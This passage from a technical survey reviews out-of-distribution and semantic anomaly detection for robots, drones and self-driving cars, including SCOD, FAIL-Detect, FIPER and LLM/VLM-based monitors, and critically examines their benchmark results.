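In practice $z$ is usually a vector of hundreds of features from inside a network, and the detector can only respond to what those features encode. The formula also assumes that the nominal data form one cloud around the mean. If the drone flies at noon and at midnight but never in between, the features may form two separate clouds, and a scene whose features fall halfway between them gets a score near zero although no nominal example is close to it. Measuring the distance to the nearest nominal examples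 avoids this, but the monitor has to store and search those examples.

### SCOD: curvature around the trained weights

*SCOD* ("sketching curvature for OoD detection") adds an uncertainty estimate to an already trained network. Training data tightly constrain some combinations of the network's weights and leave others almost free. An output is less trustworthy if it depends on the loosely constrained combinations.

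The calculation starts with $J_x$, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at input $x$ with respect to its weights. In the simplest case, where the outputs are numbers with equal noise, the matrix $F_x=J_x^\top J_x$ measures how strongly the output at $x$ reacts to small changes in the weights. Adding up these matrices over the training inputs $x_i$ approximates the curvature of the training error around the final weights. High curvature in some direction means that a small change of weights would spoil the fit, so the data have fixed that combination. Up to constants, the score is

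$$s(x)=\mathrm{tr}\Big(F_x\Big(\sum_i F_{x_i}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse well behaved, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries.

For example, a model with one weight, $f(x)=wx$, has derivative $x$ with respect to $w$, so $F_x=x^2$. If the training inputs are 1, 2 and 2, and $\lambda=1$, the bracket equals $1+4+4+1=10$. The score is then 0.1 for a new input of 1 and 10 for a new input of 10. For a linear model with several inputs, the same formula gives $x^\top(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}x$, which is close to a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero.

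A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so SCOD stores a compressed version, called a sketch, that keeps the directions of strongest curvature. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that SCOD detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than existing methods, with less computation.

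The paper calls the estimate task-relevant because it measures uncertainty about the network's output rather than about the image. It can therefore miss a fire on the landing pad. If flames barely affect how a position estimator computes its answer, $F_x$ and the score are nearly the same as for a clear pad. Similarly, both SCOD and Mahalanobis distance can miss semantic anomalies because the network processes each object in the scene as usual.

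### Choosing a threshold from nominal scores

None of these scores comes with a natural cut-off. The usual approach is to compute the score on $N$ nominal examples that played no part in training, sort the results from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(N)}$, and pick a quantile:

$$\tau=s_{(\lceil(1-\alpha)N\rceil)}$$

With 200 held-out approaches and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 190th lowest score. Ten of the 200 scores lie above it, and about 5 per cent of future nominal approaches should also score above it if they resemble the held-out ones. In the height-and-speed example, the theoretical 95 per cent quantile is 5.99, so the monitor would accept the high, fast drone and flag the low, fast one.

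The examples used to set $\tau$ have to match the unit of decision, such as a single image or a whole descent. Suppose an engineer sets $\tau$ so that 5 per cent of individual camera images exceed it. A 30-second descent at ten images per second contains 300 images, so an ordinary descent would produce 15 flagged images on average. To limit false alarms per descent, the engineer should take the highest score from each held-out descent and set $\tau$ to the desired quantile of those maxima.

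Conformal prediction refines this procedure, but any threshold set from nominal scores alone has an unknown true positive rate, because the data used to set it contain no hazards.

### Monitoring a robot controller from its successful runs

A monitor for a robot arm can use more than the camera image. Many controllers that learn by imitating people output a chunk of future actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Many are also generative, meaning they sample each chunk from a learned distribution. A monitor can therefore measure how much several sampled chunks differ, or how well one chunk agrees with the next. It can also use the controller's internal features.

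Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect turns the latest observation, and for some scores the planned actions, into one number, using successful runs only. One of its best scores uses a network $f_T$ with random weights that nobody trains. Engineers train a second network $f_\theta$ to copy the first one's output on successful runs, and the score is the copying error:

$$s(x)=\lVert f_T(x)-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

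The random outputs serve only as targets for the second network to learn, and it should reproduce them less accurately on inputs unlike its training data. Another score, logpZO, uses a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into noise with a bell-curve distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which should be larger than usual for unfamiliar observations.

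Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as fitting a square onto a peg, and two on real robots, folding a towel and wiping up a spill with two arms. They created unfamiliar conditions by raising the simulated camera 10 centimetres during a run, crumpling the towel beforehand or swapping it for a green one. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which score to choose. The most consistent score was logpZO.

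One of the baselines was STAC, the action-consistency part of Sentinel. STAC compares each batch of 256 sampled action chunks with the previous batch. In nearly all the simulated settings, it raised an alarm only after a successful run would have finished. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

The real-robot experiments also showed that unfamiliar conditions do not always lead to failure. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds from ordinary runs and then started the robot in unfamiliar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but stopping the robot at every alarm would have prevented it from finishing tasks it could do. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but this approach requires collecting those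 runs first.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to reduce such alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once. Their monitor, FIPER, applies the random-network score to the controller's internal representation of what it observes. It also samples several action chunks and computes their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter. FIPER sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

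Entropy works better than variance here because a controller may have two good options. Suppose eight samples steer a gripper around an obstacle, four fully left ($-1$) and four fully right ($+1$). Their variance is 1. If the eight samples are instead spread evenly from $-1$ to $+1$, the variance falls to 0.43, although some of them now steer into the obstacle. Entropy reverses this ranking. With the samples sorted into eight equal bins, it is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for the left-right split and $\ln 8\approx 2.08$ for the even spread.

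Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments. Requiring both an unfamiliar scene and high entropy can only reduce false alarms compared with using either sign alone. But if a controller confidently makes a wrong plan in an unfamiliar scene, its entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm when either of two scores is high. The first is a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before a VLA's final layer. These features normally depend partly on the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions, so the monitor computes them with the same noise every time. The second score measures how much a new action chunk differs from the part of the previous chunk that the robot hasn't yet executed. The monitor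 divides this difference by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre change of plan matters more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach, and then smooths the result over time.

The two scores catch different failures. Action disagreement works well when the robot moves jerkily, while the feature distance does better when the robot repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a habitual movement that doesn't fit the scene. Seligmann and colleagues tested both scores on six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark, using two VLAs, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are genuine and recall is the true positive rate. They also measured delay as a fraction of the run, averaged over thresholds, and counted a missed failure as a delay of 1.

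In simulation with X-VLA, STAC was more accurate than VLA-FAIL but slower to respond, with a precision-recall area of 1.00 versus 0.94 and a delay of 0.31 versus 0.18. With $\pi_{0.5}$, STAC's area fell to 0.45 and VLA-FAIL's to 0.72. FIPER's entropy score did slightly better, at 0.73, but it needed 32 sampled chunks per step, while VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each step.

Treating either score as a sign of failure also adds the weaker score's errors. On a real-world block task with $\pi_{0.5}$, the area under the curve was 0.95 for action disagreement alone, 0.73 for feature distance alone and 0.81 for the combination. Both scores can also stay low when a robot smoothly comes to a stop halfway through a task or carries out the wrong instruction.

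### What examples of failure add

All the monitors in the previous part learn from successful runs. Researchers can also let the robot fail, record what happened and train a classifier on both successful and failed runs. This is practical in simulation or when a failure would do little harm, as when a robot handles a spoon and a bowl, but less so when a failure would be dangerous, as when a drone flies near a fire.

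SAFE takes this approach. A small network converts the VLA's features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these numbers. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on several tasks and tested it on others. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best baseline, a nearest-neighbour distance. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 on seen tasks to 0.67 on unseen ones. These distance baselines also used failed runs, since their score was the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones.

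Labelling is a weakness of this training. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, marking the whole run as a failure teaches the detector that the good grasp was also part of it. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the single label per run but require only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin $m$. For each pair of runs, the training penalty is

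$$\max\Big(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big).$$

A second penalty encourages scores to stay higher after the sharpest jump in a failed run than before it, so the detector can learn where the failure begins without anyone labelling that moment. On unseen simulated tasks with the VLA model OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for the better version of SAFE and 0.513 for Mahalanobis distance. These figures are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 15, 20 or 25 per cent of successful runs, which are high rates for a robot that works all day.

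High test scores can also be misleading. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate on five simulated tasks from 57 to 17 per cent. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.972, while disagreement among actions did no better than chance. However, training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may partly recognise familiar runs. When the image was shifted instead of covered, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

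Mahato and Ren also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal image. Warnings were active for only 2.6 per cent of the steps, but they came in short bursts, with an average of 3.32 new warnings per run. The per-image problem from the landing example therefore also occurs in a detector with an excellent AUROC.

It isn't clear that failures are worth collecting at all. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear readout on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what the clock would predict, given an average successful run of length $\mu_T$:

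$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big)$$

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40 per cent of the task should remain at step 60. If the readout gives 70 per cent remaining, the score is 0.3. Once a run takes longer than average, the score also rises simply because time passes, so the monitor works partly as a timeout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a VLM that estimates progress from video. They used 600 simulated runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ on six tasks, and half of the runs failed. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor detected by a given point in the run, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The paper's mean detection time excludes missed failures.

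| Monitor | Trained on failed runs of this robot | Halfway | Three quarters | End | Mean detection time (share of run) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress Probes | No | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | Yes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| SAFE, running total | Yes | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Robometer, as supplied | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

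Failure data helped only slightly here. The recurrent version of SAFE detected 8 percentage points more failures, and detected them slightly earlier. Every monitor still missed at least 23 per cent of failures, and none had detected 40 per cent by the halfway point.

On a real robot arm, the progress readout did better than SAFE overall, but each task had only 20 runs. Its AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, far worse than chance, when the training data included that task, and 0.84 when they didn't. Training on a task should help, so a drop that large suggests that the per-task numbers are mostly noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the low figure to spills of a few beans, which are hard to see and can happen even when the robot moves normally.

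### One score for many causes

The garden chair and the burning debris can get the same score. A clear pad can get that score too if the drone's camera mount has come loose and begun to vibrate, in which case the drone needs a repair. Hodge and colleagues list this fault as one source of unusual data.

The formula loses the information that separates these cases when it reduces a feature vector to one number. An engineer could keep the vector and look at the direction in which it deviates. That works for height and speed, because "low and fast" describes the problem, but most of the hundreds of features inside a vision network have no such names.

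A detector trained on failed runs gives a better indication of whether an anomaly matters, because its score estimates whether the task will fail. But its training labels count a spoon that lands beside the bowl and a knife that lands on someone's hand equally as failures. To choose between landing and diverting, the drone's software needs information about what is on the pad and what would happen if the drone touched it. Neither pictures of clear pads nor a list of successes and failures contains that information.

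## Familiar objects in misleading arrangements

All the scores in the previous section depend on a network processing something unusual. But a machine can also be misled by objects that its network recognises easily. A Tesla once followed a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through it. Other Teslas have braked dangerously for stop signs pictured on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies.

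The object detector makes no obvious mistake in either case, because the truck is carrying traffic lights and the billboard does show a stop sign. Common driving datasets don't separate traffic lights that control traffic from ones a driver should ignore, so a detector that reports the truck's cargo with 99 per cent confidence is doing what its developers trained it to do. The planner then makes the mistake of applying the rule for working lights to a light that controls nothing. Confidence, ensemble disagreement and SCOD all estimate whether the detector's output is reliable, and in both cases it is reliable. The delivery drone could make an equivalent mistake if a landing-pad marking were printed on the tarpaulin of a parked lorry. It could locate the marking to the centimetre and land on the lorry.

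Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, write the definition as a formula. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the objects in an image, $R(o_i,o_j)$ the relation between two of them, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of relations that are normal in traffic. Then

$$A=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(o_i,o_j)\notin\mathcal{C}\text{ for some } o_i,o_j\in\mathcal{O}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

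where $A=1$ means that the scene is a semantic anomaly. For the truck, the relation between "traffic light" and "truck" is "carried on", which is not in $\mathcal{C}$.

The formula is easy to apply given a complete $\mathcal{C}$, but nobody can write one down. With 100 kinds of object and ten relations, there are 100,000 ordered combinations to sort into normal and abnormal, and some anomalies involve three objects or depend on the place. The case for using a language model is that its pretraining text already covers much of $\mathcal{C}$, including the fact that a traffic light on a truck is cargo.

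### From camera image to verdict

The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built for a simulated car examines two camera images per second. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts free-text names, first lists the objects in each image. The researchers gave it a vocabulary that pairs objects with their locations, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". A program then sends the list in a prompt to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model older than GPT-4.

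The prompt describes the job of a fault monitor and includes four questions about each object. Is it common to see while driving? Can it influence the car's behaviour? Can the car drive safely near it? Could it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre? The model writes out its answers, then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The model also receives a worked example, in which the car passes a cyclist, another car and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. The example classifies the balloon as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light. So the test was not strictly zero-shot, and the balloon resembles the test cases, most of which also involve something that looks like a traffic signal but isn't a working one. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the model's explanations often closely followed those in the prompt. When they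 removed the examples, the answers became more inventive but less relevant and less reliable.

The language model's judgment also depends on how the list describes the objects. The entry "truck carrying a traffic light" describes an unusual arrangement, but "truck" and "traffic light" on separate lines would also fit an ordinary junction.

### The CARLA test

Elhafsi and colleagues ran 69 scenarios in CARLA. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs or traffic lights. The others contained a stop sign on a billboard or poster, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The simulated car followed simple rules, including stopping for any stop sign it detected. In the anomalous scenarios, it stopped in unsafe places such as the middle of a junction or a freeway.

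These runs produced 50 anomalies and 1,585 observations with no anomaly in view. The table gives the true positive rate for each kind of anomaly and the false positive rate over all the harmless observations.

| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard (16) | Traffic light on truck (19) | Strange object (15) | All anomalies (50) | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model, OWL-ViT's object list | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
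| Language model, perfect object list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| SCOD | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The language model can be compared fairly directly with Mahalanobis distance, because the two monitors had almost the same false positive rate. The language model found nearly twice as many anomalies. SCOD ran at a much stricter threshold. A lower one would have caught more anomalies and raised more false alarms, so the table somewhat exaggerates the gap between SCOD and the language model.

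Some of the baselines' successes had little to do with the arrangement of objects. The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's detector often failed to recognise. This probably explains SCOD's 0.63. The elephants and boats looked like cartoons, so their appearance alone could raise the Mahalanobis distance.

With perfect object lists, the language model caught every anomaly and its false positive rate fell to 0.08, so most of its errors came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes reported things "on a billboard" when there was no billboard. The errors were worst on ordinary drives with traffic lights, where the monitor flagged 46 per cent of observations with OWL-ViT's lists and 15 per cent with perfect ones. At two images per second, a rate of 0.08 still means an average of one false alarm about every six seconds, although in practice the alarms would probably come in clusters.

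### One alert per anomaly

The figure of 0.92 also depends on how the researchers counted. They treated each period in which an anomaly was in view as a single case and counted one alert at any point during it as a detection, but they counted false alarms observation by observation.

This rule favours a monitor that raises alarms often. On the drives that included an anomaly, the language model flagged 12 per cent of the observations in which no anomaly was visible. If it had simply raised alarms at random at that rate, an anomaly that stayed in view for ten observations, or five seconds, would have counted as detected with probability

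$$1-0.88^{10}\approx 0.72.$$

Real alarms aren't random, since neighbouring images look alike and tend to be classified the same way. On the same drives, Mahalanobis distance flagged 37 per cent of the harmless observations and still detected fewer than half of the anomalies. So the counting rule alone can't explain the language model's result, but it probably makes the result look better than it is. The rule also ignores timing, so an alert in the last half-second before the truck leaves the picture counts as much as one in the first half-second, even if the car has already braked.

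### When the detector is wrong

Elhafsi and colleagues then used only the ordinary drives to measure how often each monitor gave a warning when the car's object detector made an error, such as drawing a box in the wrong place or misclassifying an object. The language model caught 9 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the cases without one, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught more. SCOD caught 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the cases without one.

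The design mostly explains this. The language model received OWL-ViT's list, not the output of the detector that was steering the car, so it had no direct way to find that detector's mistakes. The two kinds of monitor therefore complement each other, because SCOD can catch unreliable detections and the language model can catch reliable ones that the planner is about to misuse. However, running both also adds their false alarms together.

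The wording of the list caused errors too. The language model flagged "a house on the sidewalk" as an obstruction, although the house was only beside the sidewalk. In one scene, it objected to a building by the road because the building might block the car's view. In another, it accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a car should be able to obey stop signs. Reordering the objects in the prompt reversed both verdicts. The danger had not changed, so a monitor of this kind needs testing on reordered and reworded descriptions of the same scene.

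### Blocks, bowls and a purple spatula

In the driving test, the planner followed known rules, and a person could work out what would mislead it. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their approach on CLIPort, an end-to-end controller for a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. In 250 runs, they added an object that looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, they added a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks.

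This time the prompt contained no worked examples, and the simulator supplied accurate descriptions of the objects. The language model flagged 86 per cent of the lookalikes and 16 per cent of the neutral objects. People flagged all of the lookalikes and none of the neutral objects. The baseline, an autoencoder, flagged 51 per cent of the lookalikes and 24 per cent of the neutral objects. Some of the language model's disagreement with people came from vague words in the descriptions. For instance, it didn't flag a "light brown" fedora as something that could be confused with an orange bowl, though the colours look similar.

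Agreeing with people was a poor way to predict failures. The arm failed in exactly half of the runs across the two sets. The published counts, added together, show that the language model flagged 52 per cent of the failed runs and 50 per cent of the successful ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The autoencoder's was 0.54.

Better judgement about lookalikes would hardly have helped to predict failures. The arm failed in 54 per cent of the runs with a lookalike and in 46 per cent of those with a neutral object, so a monitor that matched the human classification perfectly would also have had a balanced accuracy of only 0.54. Even without an extra object, the arm failed about 30 per cent of the time. Some failures had no visible cause, as when the arm kept reaching for empty parts of the table, and a monitor that only examines the objects has no basis for predicting these. *Deployment-Time Reliability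 of Learned Robot Policies* tests one alternative, which is to give a VLM video of the robot's progress.

### Comparing scenes with the robot's own record

AESOP's fast detector, which Sinha and colleagues presented in 2024, instead compares the embedding of the current scene with those of stored nominal scenes. Each embedding comes from a prompt that describes the robot, its task and the objects in view. If $\mathcal{D}_e$ is the set of stored embeddings and $e_t$ is the current one, the score is

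$$s(e_t)=-\max_{e_i\in\mathcal{D}_e}\cos(e_i,e_t).$$

If the most similar stored scene has a cosine similarity of 0.97, the score is $-0.97$. If the best match is only 0.80, the score rises to $-0.80$, which means the scene is more unusual.

The threshold is again a high quantile of the nominal scores, such as the 95th percentile. Engineers have to leave each stored scene out of its own comparison, because it would match itself perfectly and score $-1$. The main tests used the five most similar scenes instead of one, and using five worked better when there were few stored scenes. An alarm from this detector starts a slower language model that judges whether the anomaly matters.

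The description of the robot and its task is an important part of the prompt. Sinha and colleagues found in early experiments that embedding an object's name alone didn't capture how the object related to the robot and the rest of the scene.

They first tested the detector on written descriptions of scenes. For an air taxi, which shares most of the drone's problems, they generated 18,400 scenarios. MPNet, a small embedding model with 110 million parameters, classified 93 per cent correctly, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting. Much of MPNet's advantage came from the stored record, which covered nearly every ordinary object and combination in the dataset. GPT-4 had no such record. The variety of ordinary examples in the record mattered more than their number. For example, an anomalous "swarming flock of birds" can look much like a nominal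 "flying bird" unless the record also contains other ordinary things in the sky, such as blimps.

For the harder test, Sinha and colleagues reused the 2023 CARLA drives without the strange objects. They compared GPT-4V with embeddings from CLIP, which takes the image directly, and from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Mistral, which takes a list of objects.

| Monitor | Input | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
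|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V, immediate verdict | Image | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4V, chain of thought | Image | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| CLIP embeddings, routes in the record | Image | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| CLIP embeddings, unseen routes | Image | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral embeddings, routes in the record | Corrected object list | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mistral embeddings, unseen routes | Corrected object list | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

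The apparent advantage or parity of comparing embeddings over asking GPT-4V rests partly on object lists that were corrected by hand. For the Mistral results, the researchers removed false detections from the lists and added any anomaly that OWL-ViT had missed. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected lists, accuracy was at most 0.70. GPT-4V worked from the raw images, so the fair comparison is with CLIP.

CLIP's result depends on where the car had driven before. In the main test, the record included ordinary images from the routes where anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the record, CLIP's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57. They attribute this to CLIP's embeddings, which mix a scene's appearance with its meaning, so an ordinary road also counts as unusual if the car hasn't driven it before. Mistral's false positive rate also rose, from 0.05 to 0.19,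 although they describe the text-based detectors as unaffected by differences in appearance.

This is a serious limitation for a delivery service, because a drone's first trip to a new building resembles the unseen routes. A detector that flags more than half of the ordinary views there would be of little use until the operator had recorded that building.

### Embedding parts of the image

A single vector for a whole image doesn't show where the anomaly is, and a small object may hardly affect it. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore divide each image into 256 patches and embed every patch with DINOv2, a vision model that its developers trained without text or labels. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. Its score is

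$$s_j=-\max_{i,k}\cos\!\big(e_t^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\big),$$

where $e_t^{(j)}$ is patch $j$ of the current image and $e_i^{(k)}$ is patch $k$ of stored image $i$. Patches without a close match form a map of suspicious regions. (The paper's own formula also takes the maximum over $j$. Taken literally, that would let one ordinary patch of sky hide an anomaly elsewhere in the image, but its heatmaps score the patches separately.)

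In a second version, an object detector and a segmentation model outline each object, and the monitor averages the patch embeddings inside each outline. A filter then removes very small suspicious regions, which are usually noise.

Comparing images patch by patch can still miss a misleading arrangement, because a patch that shows a traffic light resembles other patches that show traffic lights, even when the light is on a truck. When the patch-based version did flag the truck, it sometimes marked only the Cybertruck, which was missing from the nominal images, and not the traffic light on it. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that this version responds mainly to visual novelty. They suggest representing a scene as a graph of its objects, so that a monitor could assess the objects together.

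They tested both versions on the CARLA scenarios, along with a November 2024 release of GPT-4o, the successor to the model in the AESOP test. Unlike Elhafsi and colleagues, they scored every frame.

| Monitor | Stop sign, TPR | Traffic light, TPR | Strange object, TPR | All, TPR | All, FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Patches, filtered | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
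| Objects, filtered | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The patch-based version flagged harmless frames as often as anomalous ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Ronecker and colleagues call the object-based version comparable to GPT-4o, and its balanced accuracy of about 0.64 was close to GPT-4o's 0.65. The object-based version found more anomalies than GPT-4o but raised over five times as many false alarms.

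In its explanations, GPT-4o called a stop sign on a billboard a useful safety reminder. In another scene, it raised an alarm because a vehicle was badly aligned, but it described the traffic light on that vehicle as normal. The second case counts as a detection, but the alarm was correct only by luck, and a car that used the explanation to choose its response would still treat the light as real.

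These rates are far below the 0.92 of 2023, but they measure something different. If a monitor flags each anomalous frame with probability 0.33, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert in six frames is $1-0.67^6\approx 0.91$. The contrast with GPT-4V's 0.97 in the AESOP test is harder to explain. The prompts and the selection of scenes differed, so the contrast doesn't show that the newer model was worse, only that a detection rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

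### Newer models and real photographs

The models behind the 2023 and 2024 figures are now several generations old, and simulated images may have lowered their scores. Brusnicki and colleagues tested more than 30 VLMs on real driving photographs, asking only whether the scene was anomalous. GPT-5 detected 77 per cent of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 38 per cent. Their precision on a balanced set of photographs implies false positive rates of roughly 10 per cent or less. GPT-4o detected 60 per cent, well above its rate in CARLA. This is consistent with simulated images lowering the earlier scores, but the task was also different. The labels cover damaged road surfaces, bad weather and poor lighting as well as misleading arrangements, so a high score doesn't establish that a model would have recognised the lights on the truck as cargo.

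How the model was prompted made as much difference as which model was used. In SAVANT, the paper's method, a VLM first describes the scene in four layers: the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment. It then judges the scene using these descriptions and the image. With an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised the detection rate from 62 to 90 per cent, while the false positive rate implied by the published figures rose only from about 16 to 20 per cent. The same model's detection rate was 40 per cent when it judged a scene from an unstructured description without the image, which is further evidence that a text summary loses important details. The layered questions often made the smallest models' results worse.

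Brusnicki and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, on images that Gemini had labelled and people had checked. It detected 91 per cent of the anomalies with an accuracy of 94 per cent, better than any of the large models. But its judgements are not zero-shot, and the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. If Gemini made systematic mistakes that the human checkers missed, the small model could learn them and the test would count them as correct.

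In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2023 design with real photographs of 12 situations in which automated cars had failed. OWL-ViT again listed the objects, and four open language models judged whether each scene was anomalous and gave a confidence level. For a maintenance truck carrying traffic lights, the models' confidence that the scene was anomalous was 85, 85, 60 and 18 per cent. For a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs, it ranged from 14 to 95 per cent. For a police officer directing traffic, it was above 80 per cent for two models and 10 per cent or below for the other two.

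Larger models weren't consistently better. The 18 per cent figure came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and one of the 85 per cent figures came from a model with 8 billion. A threshold of 50 per cent would therefore produce opposite results for the same truck, depending on which model the engineers installed.

The design also made the task easier than it would be on the road. Loukas and colleagues had put phrases such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" into OWL-ViT's vocabulary, so someone had already thought of each anomaly. They tested no ordinary scenes, so the false positive rate is unknown.

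All of these tests use single images, but some arrangements, such as the police car weaving across the lanes in front of a Waymo, become misleading only over time. Brusnicki and colleagues left temporary changes to the road out of their layers because VLMs had reasoned poorly about time in earlier experiments. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes giving the VLM consecutive frames and checking its description against explicit expectations, for example that other vehicles follow the traffic rules. Writing these expectations amounts to specifying a small part of $\mathcal{C}$ by hand.

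VLMs can still miss cases when they are given video. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLM on 235 generated clips of unusual driving scenes. The task was to decide whether the car had behaved appropriately. When the model judged from the video alone in one step, it caught 54 per cent of the inappropriate behaviour, with a false positive rate of 0.07.

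## Whether an anomaly matters

Every anomaly in the CARLA tests was dangerous, but a delivery drone in daily service would also encounter many unfamiliar things it could safely ignore. A consequential anomaly makes it unsafe to continue the current plan, so the system should intervene. An inconsequential anomaly also departs from the nominal data, but the plan remains safe.

Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hazard or Anomaly?* that many tests fail to distinguish hazards from anomalies because they only ask a VLM whether a scene is safe or unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" to a picture of burning debris may have recognised the fire or merely reacted to something odd. Indukuri and colleagues therefore test for hazards and anomalies separately, which exposes errors that a single verdict can hide.

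### A keyboard, a burning roof and a ladder

In the AESOP hardware tests, Sinha and colleagues had a drone land on a red box surrounded by clutter. The nominal images already showed objects such as a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill on the ground. When the researchers added a keyboard, the fast detector raised an alarm, and a language model then cleared the drone to land as planned. The keyboard was new, but it didn't matter because it lay on the ground, not on the box.

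In another run, a second drone was parked on the red box. Drones on the ground appeared in the nominal images, so the object was familiar and only its position made it dangerous. The language model diverted the landing to a blue box. When a third drone occupied the blue box, the model chose to hover in a holding zone. The obstacle on the red box was the same in both runs, but the right response changed because the blue box was no longer available.

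Whether an anomaly matters can depend on the task. In the AESOP text scenarios, an air taxi is either landing on a designated building or flying towards a destination. A burning roof is equally unusual in both cases, but the taxi has to divert if it is about to land there, and can usually continue if it is passing well above.

Whether an anomaly matters also depends on the aircraft. Smoke might blind a drone that navigates by camera but not one that uses radar. A drone that can hover can wait in place for a clear view, unlike a fixed-wing aircraft. A nearly empty battery rules out distant landing sites. A monitor that receives only the camera image has none of this information.

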